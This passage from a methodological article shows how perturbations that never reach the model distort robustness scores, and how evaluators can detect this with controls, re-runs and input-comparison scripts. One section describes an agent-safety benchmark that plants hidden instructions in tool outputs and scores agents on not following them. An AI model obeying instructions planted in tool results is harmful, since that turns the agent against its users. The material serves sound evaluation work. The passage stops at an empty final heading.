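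A calculated example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Every perturbation in it is a total no-op, and the model's accuracy is 95%:

| Measure | No sampling | Sampling, with a 95% chance on every item |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over the perturbed runs | 95% | 95% |
| Lowest accuracy among five whole runs | 95% | 94% |
| Items correct in both of two versions | 95% | 90% |
| Items correct in all five versions | 95% | 77% |
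| Items with the same answer in all 24 versions | 100% | 29% |

The IMDB results suggest that the right-hand column is an extreme case, but the distortion generally runs in the same direction. Without sampling, a no-op looks like perfect robustness on every measure. If outputs are sampled, the model seems more fragile the stricter the rule is and the more versions it covers.

The two errors can also occur together. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering the original prompt correctly but only an 80% chance on each of four properly perturbed versions. It should get all five right 0.95 × 0.8⁴ = 39% of the time. If the perturbations leave the prompt unchanged, it gets all five right 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. The evaluator then reports an 18-point drop that is entirely due to sampling, and misses a further 38-point drop that working perturbations would have revealed.

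### Rankings

Evaluators often compare perturbations to decide which weakness to fix first. Unequal values of q can put them in the wrong order:

| | Fall on changed items | No-op share, q | Observed fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 10 points | 60% | 4.0 points |
| Perturbation B | 6 points | 10% | 5.4 points |

A does more harm than B on the inputs it changes, but B appears worse. When A is more harmful, the order reverses if (1 − q_A) / (1 − q_B) is less than d_B / d_A. Here the first ratio is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, and the second is 0.6.

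This probably happens in practice. In NL-Augmenter's results on SST-2, model-based transformations lowered scores more than rule-based ones (11.3 points against 9.2), but they also changed far more of the texts. Dividing each group's average drop by the average share of texts it changed gives 11.9 points for the model-based group and 14.2 for the rule-based one. This calculation is rough because it divides one group average by another, and the two groups changed different texts.

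If the perturbation disappears before tokenisation, q is the same for every model, so each model's expected drop shrinks by the same factor and the order of the drops is preserved. If it disappears in the tokeniser, q can differ between models. Even when q is the same, unchanged inputs can hide a change in which model scores higher. Suppose model X scores 82% and model Y 80%, and the perturbation lowers X's score by 5 points and Y's by 1 when it changes every input. Y then leads by 79% to 77%, but with q = 0.6, X stays ahead by 80.0% to 79.6%.

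Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Unchanged inputs in such a study would tend to make rankings look more stable than they are, although random variation between runs can reorder closely matched models even when the inputs are unchanged.

### All items, or only the changed ones?

A study's estimand is the quantity it sets out to estimate. In the opening example, the estimand could be the effect over all items assigned the perturbation, which is a fall of 6 points, or the effect over only the items it changed, which is a fall of 10 points. Similarly, a drug trial can be analyzed over everyone assigned the drug or over only those who took it.

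The average fall across all items predicts the fall in real use only if the unchanged items would also stay unchanged there. Suppose that, of the 400 unchanged questions, 250 contain nothing to contract and a faulty cache lost the changes to the other 150. Users who wrote contractions wherever possible would change 750 questions instead of 600. If the lost 150 are as sensitive as the 600 that changed, the fall in use would be 7.5 points instead of 6. An evaluator should therefore fix software faults and rerun the test, and include unchanged items in the average only if the perturbation has nothing to change in them.

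The figure for changed items is closer to what people usually mean by robustness, but those items are a selected group. In the example, the model originally got 75% of them right, compared with 91% of the others. An evaluator who compares the perturbed score on the changed items, 65%, with the published benchmark score of 81.4% will report a fall of 16.4 points, of which 6.4 are due to the changed items being harder to begin with.

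This kind of bias is hard to remove in a trial because researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug over the same period. In an evaluation, the model answers both versions of each question, so comparing them removes the difference in difficulty. The 10 points are therefore a fair estimate of the effect on those 600 questions.

Results on the changed items are not necessarily a fair estimate for the unchanged ones. A model that gets 91% of the unchanged questions right might lose only 2 points on them if somebody found a way to perturb them. Dividing the observed fall by 1 − q, the share of items that changed, gives the effect on those items only. Trial statisticians sometimes divide in the same way, by the share of patients who took the drug, but they have to assume that being assigned the drug without taking it has no effect. Evaluators can rely on the corresponding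 assumption, because an identical input can't affect the answer beyond random variation.

Selection also complicates comparisons between perturbations. If contractions mostly change questions with negation and number formats mostly change questions about money, their effects may differ because the questions differ. Comparing the perturbations only on questions that both change solves this, but there may be very few such questions.

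Ackerman and colleagues use the second estimand, calculating each method's rate over only the paragraphs (named parts of a COBOL program) that it changed. They point out that a high rate may not be a concern if the variation seldom occurs in practice, which is a good reason to publish both figures. The effect on changed items shows how severe a perturbation is when it applies, while the effect on all items also depends on how often it applies.

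### A minimum report

For each perturbation, an evaluator could give all of this in a few lines. The following entry uses the invented figures from this section and assumes that every unchanged question had nothing to contract:

| | Contractions |
|---|---|
| Items recorded as perturbed | 1,000 |
| Items whose delivered input changed | 600 |
| No-op share, q | 40% (nothing to contract) |
| Accuracy, all items | 81.4% to 75.4%, a fall of 6.0 points |
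| Accuracy, changed items only | 75.0% to 65.0%, a fall of 10.0 points |
| Flip rate, all items | 8.4% |
| Flip rate, changed items only | 12.0% |
| Re-run baseline | 3.0% |
| Rule for unchanged items | Kept, and counted under "all items" |

Evaluators should report the estimates with confidence intervals, and the value of q with a note saying whether they compared the stored records, the final prompts or the tokens.

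A report should give q for each perturbation, because the average can hide one that changes nothing. If one of ten perturbations is a total no-op and the others change every item, the average q is only 10%.

The re-run baseline has to match the measure. For a comparison of two runs, one extra run on the original inputs is enough for a first estimate. For a score that requires the right answer in all five versions, the baseline is the share of items the model gets right in all five runs on the original prompt. With the figures above, that baseline would be 77%, so a perturbed score of 77% would not indicate fragility.

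The rule for handling unchanged items can hide q. An evaluator may keep such items, drop them, redraw the perturbation until something changes, or substitute a different perturbation. Any of the last three can bring q to 0 in the final dataset, so the report should also give the share of items that the first attempt left unchanged. Otherwise a reader can't distinguish a perturbation that changed all 1,000 questions from one that changed only 100, with the other 900 dropped.

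## Can the results alone reveal that nothing changed?

The surest way to find a silent no-op is to compare the original and perturbed prompts, but a reader often has only a table of scores or, at best, the model's answer to each question. The scores help little. The answers are more useful, and an evaluator who can rerun the model can learn even more.

### An unchanged average

Perturbations that do change the input often barely move the score, so a nearly unchanged score is grounds for suspicion but not proof that nothing changed. In Tran's study, swapping easily confused words changed about fifty answers for each model but lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.85 percentage points, or about ten of the 1,172 school science questions in the ARC-Challenge benchmark. One model correctly chose wind as the option that is not a form of precipitation, but chose snow when the question began "Which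 off the following".

Suppose fifty of the 1,172 answers switch between right and wrong, each equally likely to go either way. These changes can largely cancel, so there is an 88% chance that accuracy stays within one point of its original value. A no-op would normally keep it within a point too, so a small change in accuracy hardly helps to distinguish a no-op from a real perturbation. An exactly equal score is more suspicious, but in this example a real perturbation would still produce one by chance 11% of the time.

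### Identical answers on every item

When the software uses no random sampling and runs on a fixed setup, the same prompt gets the same answer. A total no-op then leaves every answer identical, which a working perturbation rarely does. Tran's word swaps changed about 4% of answers. At that rate, the chance that none of 500 answers would change is about one in a billion. If a milder perturbation changes one answer in 500 on average, the chance is 37%, so identical answers would be much weaker evidence of a no-op.

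Identical long replies are better evidence of an unchanged input than identical single-letter answers. A reply of several hundred words gives the model many chances to choose a different word, so 500 identical long replies are very hard to explain unless the input was the same. A confident model that answers with one letter could easily give the same 500 letters after a mild perturbation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly concludes that small numerical differences between runs affect short answers less, because short answers contain fewer tokens, and also affect confident models less.

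The best evidence is the model's answer probabilities, if the evaluator has published them. A typo that leaves the model's choice at B will still usually shift the probability of B slightly, so if the log-likelihoods of all four options match to the last digit on every question, the model almost certainly received the same input twice. The same comparison can detect a partial no-op. If the log-likelihoods match exactly on 400 of 1,000 questions and differ on the other 600, the no-op share, q, is probably about 40%.

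### Why the same prompt can get different answers

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that models behind an API still give varying outputs for the same input when the temperature is set to zero. This setting should remove all randomness, because it makes the model always choose the most probable next token.

The main cause, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), is that servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. If a computer keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a difference like this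 can change which one ranks first. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch, but the user doesn't control which batch a request lands in.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect on small models. They ran each text alone twice and found no changes. When they ran the same texts in batches of 32, the most probable token changed at only 62 of 32,640 steps. But a single changed token can change the rest of a reply. In another experiment, a fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters answered 256 maths problems both alone and in batches of 32, and 53.8% of its replies differed somewhere.

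Whether to expect identical replies therefore depends on the setup. For one model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no numerical differences at any batch size they tried when the texts were 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, they found none in batches of 32 but did find some in batches of 8 and 16. Some serving software, including LMSYS's SGLang, has a mode that removes this variation. Reasoning models are especially prone to the variation, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, because a tiny early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

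A few changed replies from a served model don't prove that the perturbation reached it, because its replies may vary even when the input is unchanged. If they normally do, even a no-op should produce some differences among 500 long replies. When there are none, a likely cause is a cache that returned the old replies without calling the model.

Server changes between runs may also cause different answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns users that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs, and provides a "system_fingerprint" field to help them track server changes. An evaluator who saves this field can check whether it changed between the original and perturbed runs.

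### Comparing the perturbed run with a re-run

If answers vary even when the prompts stay the same, the evaluator needs three runs: the original, a re-run on the same prompts, and the perturbed run. If the perturbation changed none of the prompts, the perturbed run is another re-run, so its answers should differ from the original answers about as often as the re-run's do. These differences are easy to count on multiple-choice questions because, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes, each answer is one letter.

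Here is an invented result for 500 questions:

| | Perturbed answer same as original | Perturbed answer different |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run answer same as original | 466 | 14 |
| Re-run answer different | 11 | 9 |

The re-run changed 20 answers (4.0%) and the perturbed run changed 23 (4.6%). On 475 questions, both runs kept the original answer or both changed it, so these questions don't help to tell the runs apart. Of the other 25, 14 changed only in the perturbed run and 11 only in the re-run. If the perturbation did nothing, each of the 25 was equally likely to fall on either side. Tossing 25 fair coins gives a split at least as uneven as 14 to 11 about 69% of the time, so the results show no sign that the perturbation had any effect.

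This calculation is McNemar's exact test. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used it to compare two versions of a model on the same questions. An earlier analysis had ignored the pairing and overstated their confidence.

Suppose instead that 36 questions had changed only in the perturbed run, while the number that changed only in the re-run was still 11. Tossing a coin 47 times would produce a split this uneven less than once in 2,000 attempts. The runs must then have differed by more than ordinary variation, most likely in their input.

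The first result is harder to interpret because it could come from a no-op, a robust model, or a perturbation that reached only some of the questions. The perturbed run's excess flip rate of 0.6 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −1.4 to 2.6 points. If earlier tests had shown that this perturbation raises the model's flip rate by 8 points when it reaches every question, an excess of at most 2.6 points would mean that it reached no more than about a third of them, since unchanged questions shrink the excess in proportion. Without such an estimate, the comparison can't show whether the model is robust or never received the change.

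The runs must also happen under the same conditions. If the evaluator does the re-run on a quiet night and the perturbed run on a busy afternoon, the batches will differ, and a no-op could change more answers than the re-run did. Alternating requests from the three runs avoids this. The re-run must also bypass any cache, or the baseline will be zero because the harness returned stored answers.

One re-run may be enough for hundreds of short questions, but coding agents are expensive to run and their results vary a lot, so researchers usually have few tasks and need many runs of each. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran agents 20 times on each original program and once on each of 20 rewritten versions that behaved identically. The average success rate fell by up to 6.7 points, with statistically significant drops in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software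 and benchmark.

The agents also took up to 9.9% more steps and cost up to 22.9% more on the rewritten programs, even in some combinations where the success rate hardly changed. When the success rate is flat, a rise in steps or cost therefore suggests that the change did reach the agent.

Repetition can also reveal a shift on a single question. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) collected 30 answers to each original question and 30 more with irrelevant sentences placed before the question, then compared the two distributions. Comparing only one answer from each set could easily miss a drop from 27 correct answers out of 30 to 18. But two sets of answers to the same prompt will also differ a little, so someone looking for a no-op should collect a second set of 30 from the original prompt.

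### Positive and negative controls

Running a control requires access to the harness but not to the prompts it builds. A negative control runs the perturbation code but leaves every question unchanged, so it should change about as many answers as an ordinary re-run. If it changes more, the code is probably altering something else, such as the few-shot examples, and that change may also explain some of the changed answers in the typo run. If the typo run changes no more answers than the negative control, the typos may not be reaching the model.

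A simple positive control replaces each question with an unrelated one while keeping the original options and answer key. The photosynthesis question might become "Who wrote *Hamlet*?", still followed by four gases. A model that receives the replaced questions can only guess, so its accuracy should fall from 81.4% to about 25% (between 21% and 29% on 500 questions). It may stay a little higher if some wrong options look implausible whatever the question is.

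If accuracy stays at 81.4%, the new questions are probably not reaching the model. If it falls only to 53.2%, halfway between the two figures, the model is probably receiving them on about half the items.

A perturbation can change the input without lowering the score if the model doesn't need the part that changed. On LIBERO-Object, the scene reveals the task, so a positive control that replaced the robot's instructions could look like a no-op.

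A positive control also tests only the code that it uses, so passing it doesn't show that other perturbations work. Suppose the control overwrites the question field, while the typo tool saves its text in a new field that the harness never reads. The control lowers accuracy to the expected 25%, but the typo run is still a no-op. A perturbation that uses the correct field can still leave most questions unchanged. A contraction rule, for example, might find something to contract in only 30 of 500 questions, and the control wouldn't reveal this because it changes every question.

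It is usually better to run the perturbation itself at an extreme strength, for example by setting the typo tool to replace every letter. This tests the same function, setting and field as the real run. It can still miss a no-op caused by the ordinary strength, since a typo rate of 1% leaves most 50-character questions unchanged. Some perturbations also can't be made stronger. For example, a text with nothing to contract stays the same at any setting.

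### Failed attacks in adversarial research

Researchers who study adversarial examples have dealt with a similar problem for years. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model fail, often an image changed too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers test defences against such inputs by attacking the defended model. If the attack code is faulty, the attack fails and the defence looks strong.

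Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend testing the attack in cases where it must succeed. Allowing larger changes to the image should never make the attack less successful, and very large changes should reduce the model to guessing. With no limit, the attack should succeed every time, since it could turn the image into a picture of something else. If it doesn't, the researcher is applying it incorrectly. They also suggest trying a new attack on models known to be insecure or deliberately made so. But they warn against following their list mechanically, because an ineffective defence could satisfy every item on it.

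According to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021), researchers mostly neglected this advice. The paper cites 13 later defences whose evaluations had again overstated robustness, and it proposes six automatic warning signs. One is that an attack fails even with no limit on its changes. Another concerns the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. If the gradient is zero, the attack has no direction to follow and may leave the image unchanged.

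Both signs appeared when Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluation of a defence called defensive distillation. The defended model seemed to keep 95% accuracy under attack, but accuracy fell to 1% after they repaired the attack.

They also describe a fault very close to a silent no-op. AutoAttack, a popular collection of attacks, returns the original image if it can't find an adversarial one. This does no harm when the researcher attacks the tested model directly. But in a transfer test, the researcher attacks a substitute model and gives the resulting images to the target model. If the attack on the substitute fails, the target receives an unaltered image, and its correct answer may count as resistance to an attack.

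Most failed attacks are not no-ops, because they change the image without fooling the model. The same diagnostic principle applies, though, and later work took it further. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test that slightly modifies the defended model so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial version. Any correct attack must then succeed. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test, while stronger attacks that broke those defences passed it.

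An evaluator can check an invariance test with a fragile "model", such as a short program that answers correctly if the prompt exactly matches the original and incorrectly otherwise. If every perturbation changes its prompt, the program's accuracy will be zero. If it scores 40%, then 40% of the prompts are unchanged.

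## How can an evaluator check that the change took effect?

An evaluator who can run the harness doesn't have to infer anything from scores or answers. The delivered inputs of both runs are data, and a script can compare them before anyone pays for a model call. To collect them, the evaluator runs the harness twice with a stand-in for the model, a small function that stores what it receives and returns a dummy answer. In simplified Python:

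```python
sent = defaultdict(list)

def stand_in(run, item_id, tokens):
    sent[run, item_id].append(tokens)
    return DUMMY_ANSWER

run_harness(items, None, model=stand_in, run="original")
notes = run_harness(items, "typos", model=stand_in, run="perturbed")

count = Counter()
for item in items:
    before = sorted(sent["original", item.id])
    after = sorted(sent["perturbed", item.id])
    if not after:
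        status = "lost"              # the harness never called the model
    elif after == before:
        nothing = notes[item.id] == "nothing to change"
        status = "inapplicable" if nothing else "lost"
    elif intended(item, before, after):
        status = "changed"
    else:
        status = "unexpected"
    log(item.id, status)
    count[status] += 1

q = (count["inapplicable"] + count["lost"]) / len(items)
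if count["lost"] or count["unexpected"] or q > Q_LIMIT:
    stop("perturbation check failed")
```

The script saves both sets of inputs, compares them item by item, labels each item, and stops if the labels break limits the evaluator set in advance. The function `intended` checks that the difference is the one the evaluator wanted, and its details depend on the perturbation.

The stand-in should sit as close to the model as possible. In lm-eval, a recorder outside the component that wraps the model would store text instead of tokens and miss a tokeniser that turns capitals into lower case. A stand-in in the right place also exposes a cache that stores answers under the item's identifier, because the list for that item stays empty. (The test runs need a cache of their own, or their dummy answers could turn up in the real results.)

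With log-likelihood scoring, the harness sends one sequence per answer option, so the script keeps a list of sequences for each item. It sorts each list because the order of the sequences doesn't matter. Without sorting, the script would wrongly count the shuffled gases under the cloze template as a change.

For long inputs, the evaluator can instead store hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data. Equal inputs always have equal hashes, and with a standard method such as SHA-256, different inputs practically never do. Python's built-in `hash` function is unsuitable because, by default, it gives the same text a different value each time the program starts, so two separate runs would seem to differ on every item. Hashes don't show how two inputs differ, so it makes sense to keep the full text of at least a sample.

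The paid run may still use different settings from the test run. If the harness saves hashes in the paid run too, the evaluator can confirm that the model received the inputs the script checked.

### Inapplicable or lost?

The comparison looks the same whether a question had nothing to contract or the harness dropped its contraction. An evaluator can tell these cases apart only if the perturbation function reports when it found nothing to change. The documentation of text_sensitivity, a Python library for testing text models, says a perturbation function should return `None` if it applied no perturbation.

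Many perturbation functions return only text. One in the Python library qstn swaps neighbouring characters at random and returns the result without indicating whether anything changed. Counting the swaps wouldn't be enough, because swapping the two f's in "coffee" leaves the word as it was. The function should compare its output with its input before reporting a change.

The script counts an unchanged item as lost unless the perturbation function reported that there was nothing to change. This default catches the case where the user's setting never reaches the perturbation code. The function then never runs, so it makes no such report, and the script counts all 1,000 items as lost.

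In the earlier example, 250 of 1,000 questions contain nothing to contract, and a faulty cache loses the changes to another 150. The no-op share is 40%, the same as on a benchmark where 400 of 1,000 questions have nothing to contract. The script distinguishes the two cases because it labels the 150 items as lost and then stops.

Every lost item is a fault, so the limit for those can be zero. The limit for q has to allow for items that legitimately stay the same, and the evaluator can often estimate how many to expect. A random shuffle of four options returns the original order on about 42 of 1,000 questions, give or take 6. A limit of 5% would therefore stop about 8% of good runs, while 7% would stop almost none. For contractions, the evaluator can count the questions that contain phrases such as "do not". It is best to make these estimates before measuring q, because it is easy to find reasons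 why a value such as 40% is normal after seeing it.

### Why "different" is not enough

Suppose the template prints the current time at the top of every prompt, and the typo tool fails. All 1,000 prompts still differ between the two runs, so q appears to be 0 and the check passes, although no question contains a typo. A stray space would have the same effect, as would the camera settings that leaked from LIBERO-Plus's filenames into its instructions.

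As a safeguard, the evaluator can send the original questions through the stand-in twice. The two sets of inputs should match exactly. If they differ, the harness caused the difference, and the evaluator can hold the clock or the random seed constant and start again.

For small edits, a script can also find the stretch of text that changed:

```python
def changed_span(a, b):
    start = 0
    while start < min(len(a), len(b)) and a[start] == b[start]:
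        start += 1
    end = 0
    while end < min(len(a), len(b)) - start and a[-1-end] == b[-1-end]:
        end += 1
    return a[start:len(a)-end], b[start:len(b)-end]
```

An evaluator can remove the text that the original and perturbed prompts share at the start and end, then compare what remains with the edit the typo tool recorded. If the only change is from "take" to "tske", the remaining text is "a" and "s", which should match the recorded edit. If only the time in the prompt changed, from 09:14 to 09:52, the remaining text is "14" and "52". If both changed, it is everything from the time to the typo. Neither of these last two results matches the recorded edit. This comparison works better on the rendered text than on tokens, because one wrong letter can change how the tokeniser splits the whole word.

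Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) ran a check of this kind in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*. They tested whether language models can translate ordinary mathematical proofs into Lean 4, a formal language in which a computer can verify every step. Some of their perturbations are small edits that a faithful translation should keep, even when they introduce an error. For example, if a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14 and the edit changes 14 to 16, the model should write 16 in Lean.

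This is a directional test, so a model that writes 14 fails, but it would also write 14 if it never received the edit. Failure was by far the most common result. Five of the seven models, comprising a general-purpose model and models built to find proofs, kept the edit on average in only 6.3% of the cases where a number or symbol in the proof had changed and the output clearly contained the old or the new version. A total no-op would have produced nearly the same figure, so evidence that the inputs changed is needed to interpret the result.

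Gui and colleagues designed their edits to be very unlikely to leave the text unchanged. A language model marked places to edit, rules removed the unsuitable ones, and a fixed procedure made the change. The procedure changed numbers up to 10 by between 1 and 3, so the new number always differed from the old one. Problems with no suitable place got no edit, so only 130 of the 244 problem statements from the miniF2F benchmark have a version with an altered symbol. A script then compared each edited text with its original, character by character, and found exactly one contiguous changed span in each of the 2,637 cases.

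The script compared stored texts, so it didn't check what the models received. Some of the models' answers give evidence that edits reached them. ProofBridge, a model trained for this kind of translation, kept 41.8% of the number and symbol edits to proofs, which it couldn't have done without receiving them. Even 6.3% would be surprising if no edits had arrived, because a model has no other reason to write an edited number such as 16. The harness could still have lost some edits before they reached the models.

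Gui and colleagues also had two language models reword whole problems and proofs. A paraphrase changes the text in many places, so a rule about one span can't check it. The researchers instead checked that the numbers and symbols were preserved. All of them were in 96.4% of the 2,976 rewritten texts, and the other 3.6% differed only in formatting, such as a number written out in words. A verbatim copy would also pass this check. The researchers also read 100 pairs and found that only the wording had changed. If none of those 100 was a copy, the share of copies among all the texts is probably below 3%, but that could still be about 90 texts. Testing whether each rewritten text is identical to its original would find any copies with almost no extra work.

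When a perturbation replaces a whole document, the script can require the new text to match the intended replacement exactly. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) studied agents that serve simulated customers and read three documents: a policy, descriptions of the tools, and the tools' error messages. Chen translated these into Chinese, separately and together, and accepted a set of runs only after a check confirmed that each document listed as translated matched the stored translation byte for byte and that every other document was still the English original.

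An evaluator needs both parts of this check to attribute an effect to the right document. With everything in English, 9.81% of runs degenerated into a series of nearly empty replies. That rate fell to 0.65% when only the tool descriptions were in Chinese, 2.59% when only the policy was, and 4.54% when only the error messages were.

Even an exact match confirms only what the harness loads, which the agent may never receive. The agent receives an error message only after a tool call fails, so the translated messages never reached it in runs without errors. That may be one reason they had the smallest effect, although Chen warns against reading much into the ranking of the three effects.

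### Tests of the perturbation tool

Tran published an unusually thorough set of tests for a perturbation library. Most of them would pass a tool that simply returned its input:

| Test | Result | Would a no-op pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Same output over 20 repeats across five seeds | All 63 rule-based perturbations passed | Yes |
| Declared seed sensitivity matches observed behaviour | All 63 passed | Only if declared insensitive |
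| Same output from the library and over the network | All 378 comparisons matched | Yes |
| A language model judges that the meaning is the same | 67% on average for ordinary perturbations | Yes |
| Edit distance between the two texts | Medians from 0.13 to 0.52 for the groups he cites | No |

Repeatability is worth testing because an evaluator can't reproduce a result if the typos change each time. But a function that returns its input unchanged also passes a repeatability test, so passing doesn't show that any typos were added.

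The seed test is more revealing. Each perturbation in Tran's catalogue has a flag that shows whether its output depends on the random seed. A typo tool should give different typos for different seeds, while a tool that converts everything to capitals should give the same output for every seed. If the typo tool broke and returned its input, its output would be the same for every seed, which contradicts its flag. The test would miss the same fault in the capitals tool, because that tool's output isn't supposed to vary with the seed.

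To test whether perturbations preserve meaning, Tran gave 313 pairs of texts to Llama-3.3-70B and asked for three judgements on each. Changes to formatting, padding and conventions such as quotation marks scored 100%. Perturbations that deliberately change the content averaged 15%, so the judge wasn't approving everything. But it would also approve any pair of identical texts, and the conventions group includes rules for emoji and abbreviations, which leave most texts unchanged.

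This is why Tran also reports edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, scaled for length. He chose it over a measure of similarity in meaning because that measure largely tracks the judge's verdicts (a rank correlation of 0.57), while edit distance is "nearly orthogonal" to them (−0.37). A correlation of −0.37 isn't that small. A better reason is that an edit distance of zero proves the text is unchanged, whatever the judge's verdict.

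Even edit distance can hide a no-op if the report gives only a median for each group of perturbations. One perturbation in a group of eleven could return every input unchanged without moving the median much. The evaluator needs the number of inputs with an edit distance of zero for each perturbation.

Tran acknowledges that these tests are small, using only six hand-picked texts. Few of those texts are in JSON, so the meaning scores for the six perturbations that rewrite JSON schemas are based on very few pairs.

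Comparing meaning and edit distance revealed two defects in the perturbation code, which Tran corrected. His paper doesn't identify them, so they can't count as documented silent no-ops.

His library also allows a simple test that would catch many of them. It has its own versions of ten Brittlebench perturbations and can also run Brittlebench's original code. With the same seed, the two outputs should match byte for byte. If one version stopped working, the outputs would differ on any text that the other version changes.

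### A delivery record for agents

A stand-in can't replace the model in a test of agents, because the agent's own actions determine what it reads. The harness has to record delivery of the perturbation during the real run, as HarnessAudit (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does. HarnessAudit tests how safely agents behave in 210 tasks from areas such as finance and healthcare, and 105 of the tasks have five perturbed versions each. Two versions hide instructions in the text a tool returns, two make the user's goal ambiguous, and one makes a tool fail.

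The hidden instructions and tool failures reach the agent only if it calls the right tool. The benchmark's generator therefore chooses tools that a correct solution uses. It also stores a marker with each perturbation, such as a distinctive string, to show whether the perturbation arrived. Each run records whether the harness delivered the perturbation, and only delivered perturbations receive a stability score.

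Without that record, the scoring rules would give misleadingly high scores in some tests and misleadingly low scores in others. For hidden instructions, the agent gets 0.35 for not passing on the planted string, 0.30 for not doing what the instructions ask, 0.20 for continuing with its task and 0.15 for avoiding suspicious actions. An agent that never received the instructions and did its job normally would score a perfect 1. For a tool failure, 0.35 of the score depends on acknowledging the failure. If the tool actually worked, the agent has no failure to acknowledge and seems dishonest.

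The published scores suggest that most of the scored instructions were delivered. The ten combinations of model and software averaged between 0.17 and 0.24 on hidden instructions, far below the score of 1 that an undelivered instruction would usually get.

Scoring only delivered perturbations introduces a selection effect, because it keeps only the runs in which the agent called the relevant tool. The main results table lists the scores but not the share of perturbations delivered, so a reader can't tell whether two agents faced the same set of perturbations.

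A distinctive string also works only where the perturbation adds text. In a test of typos, adding the string would be a second change to the input, and a much stranger one than the typo.

HarnessAudit also guards against outdated perturbations. Suppose someone generates a perturbed version of a task and later edits the task so that the agent needs a different tool. The old perturbation would alter the output of a tool that the agent no longer calls. Liu and colleagues therefore store a hash of the task file with each perturbed version. If the hash doesn't match the current file, the software rejects the perturbed version by default. LIBERO-PRO's example code, by contrast, reuses old files whenever the folder exists.

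The user can override the guard with the `allow-stale-perturbation` option. This is reasonable, because even correcting a comma in the task file changes the hash. But the hash covers only the task file, so the guard would presumably not detect changes to the tool catalogues and test data, which are in separate files.

The software also flags any run with no tool calls and no final answer. The usual cause is a missing log or a failed harness, but without the flag, the agent could look perfectly safe because the run contains no safety violations.

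### What a closed interface hides

With a closed model, the stand-in can record only the request that leaves the evaluator's computer. The provider's software may then shorten the text, add its own instructions, convert everything to tokens, or return a stored answer. The evaluator doesn't see these steps, so a label of "changed" means only that the requests differed.

Many providers report the number of input tokens, which gives some further evidence. A typo such as "tske" usually adds a token or two, so if the count rises by the expected amount, the typo probably reached the tokeniser. An unchanged count is only weak evidence that a change was lost. Tran found that doubling a space made the token sequence longer, but that swapping two easily confused words could change a model's answer without changing the number of tokens.

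An evaluator can also ask the model to repeat the question word for word. If it writes "tske", the typo reached the model. If it writes "take", the provider may have removed the typo or the model may have corrected it. A model's tendency to correct errors can be strong. In one Lean proof, Gui and colleagues changed "Rewrite 4 as 2²" to "Rewrite 4 as 5²", and ProofBridge still wrote 2².

A positive control can show that the provider passes large changes on to the model. But the control would still succeed if the provider removed only double spaces before the input reached the model. A test of double spaces on a closed model can therefore support a claim about the whole service, but not about the model inside it.

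### Planting a known no-op

The checking script may also contain mistakes. The best way to test it is to break the perturbation on purpose and see whether the script reports the failure.

Chen did this for the software that scores agents on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Chen wrote 21 broken versions of the scoring function in seven classes, such as a scorer that always passes the agent and one that ignores the database, and then tested whether a set of eight checks could find the faults. The tests used two τ-bench task sets and one artificial one, giving 63 combinations of broken scorer and task set. A separate probe had confirmed that the broken scorer behaved differently from the working one in 57 of these. The checks caught 54 of the 57 and raised no alarm on the working scorer.

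The three misses were the same fault, a scorer that suppresses its own errors, repeated on each task set. One check was supposed to test what happens when the scorer reports an error. Because the scorer never reported the error, the check recorded the case as "not applicable" instead of as a fault.

The script at the start of this section has the same weakness. If the typo function catches its own error and returns `None`, every affected item looks inapplicable. A limit on q would stop a run where this happened to all 1,000 items, but perhaps not one where it happened to 50. To detect the smaller failure, the evaluator needs a second way to decide whether a perturbation applies, such as a separate search for phrases that can be contracted.

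Chen's probe is also worth copying, but it works only if the evaluator plants the no-op in an item that the perturbation would otherwise change. If a question has nothing to contract, leaving it unchanged is not a fault, and the script will correctly report none.

It helps to plant faults at several points, because each method of comparison misses some of them:

| Planted fault | Compare stored questions | Compare prompts | Compare inputs at the model | Also check the changed span |
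|---|---|---|---|---|
| The typo function returns its input | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The template reads the old question field | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The tokeniser undoes a switch to capitals | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The cache returns the old answer | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The template reads the old field and prints the time | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

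(The last column assumes that the evaluator also compares the inputs at the model.)

To test whether the script counts lost typos correctly, the evaluator can disable the typo tool on some of the questions, for example a random 100 out of 1,000. The script should then label exactly those 100 as lost, except any in which the tool would have made no typo anyway.

A script that passes such tests may still miss real faults. Chen points out that the author constructed every broken version, so the detection rate applies only to those faults.

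### Costs and false alarms

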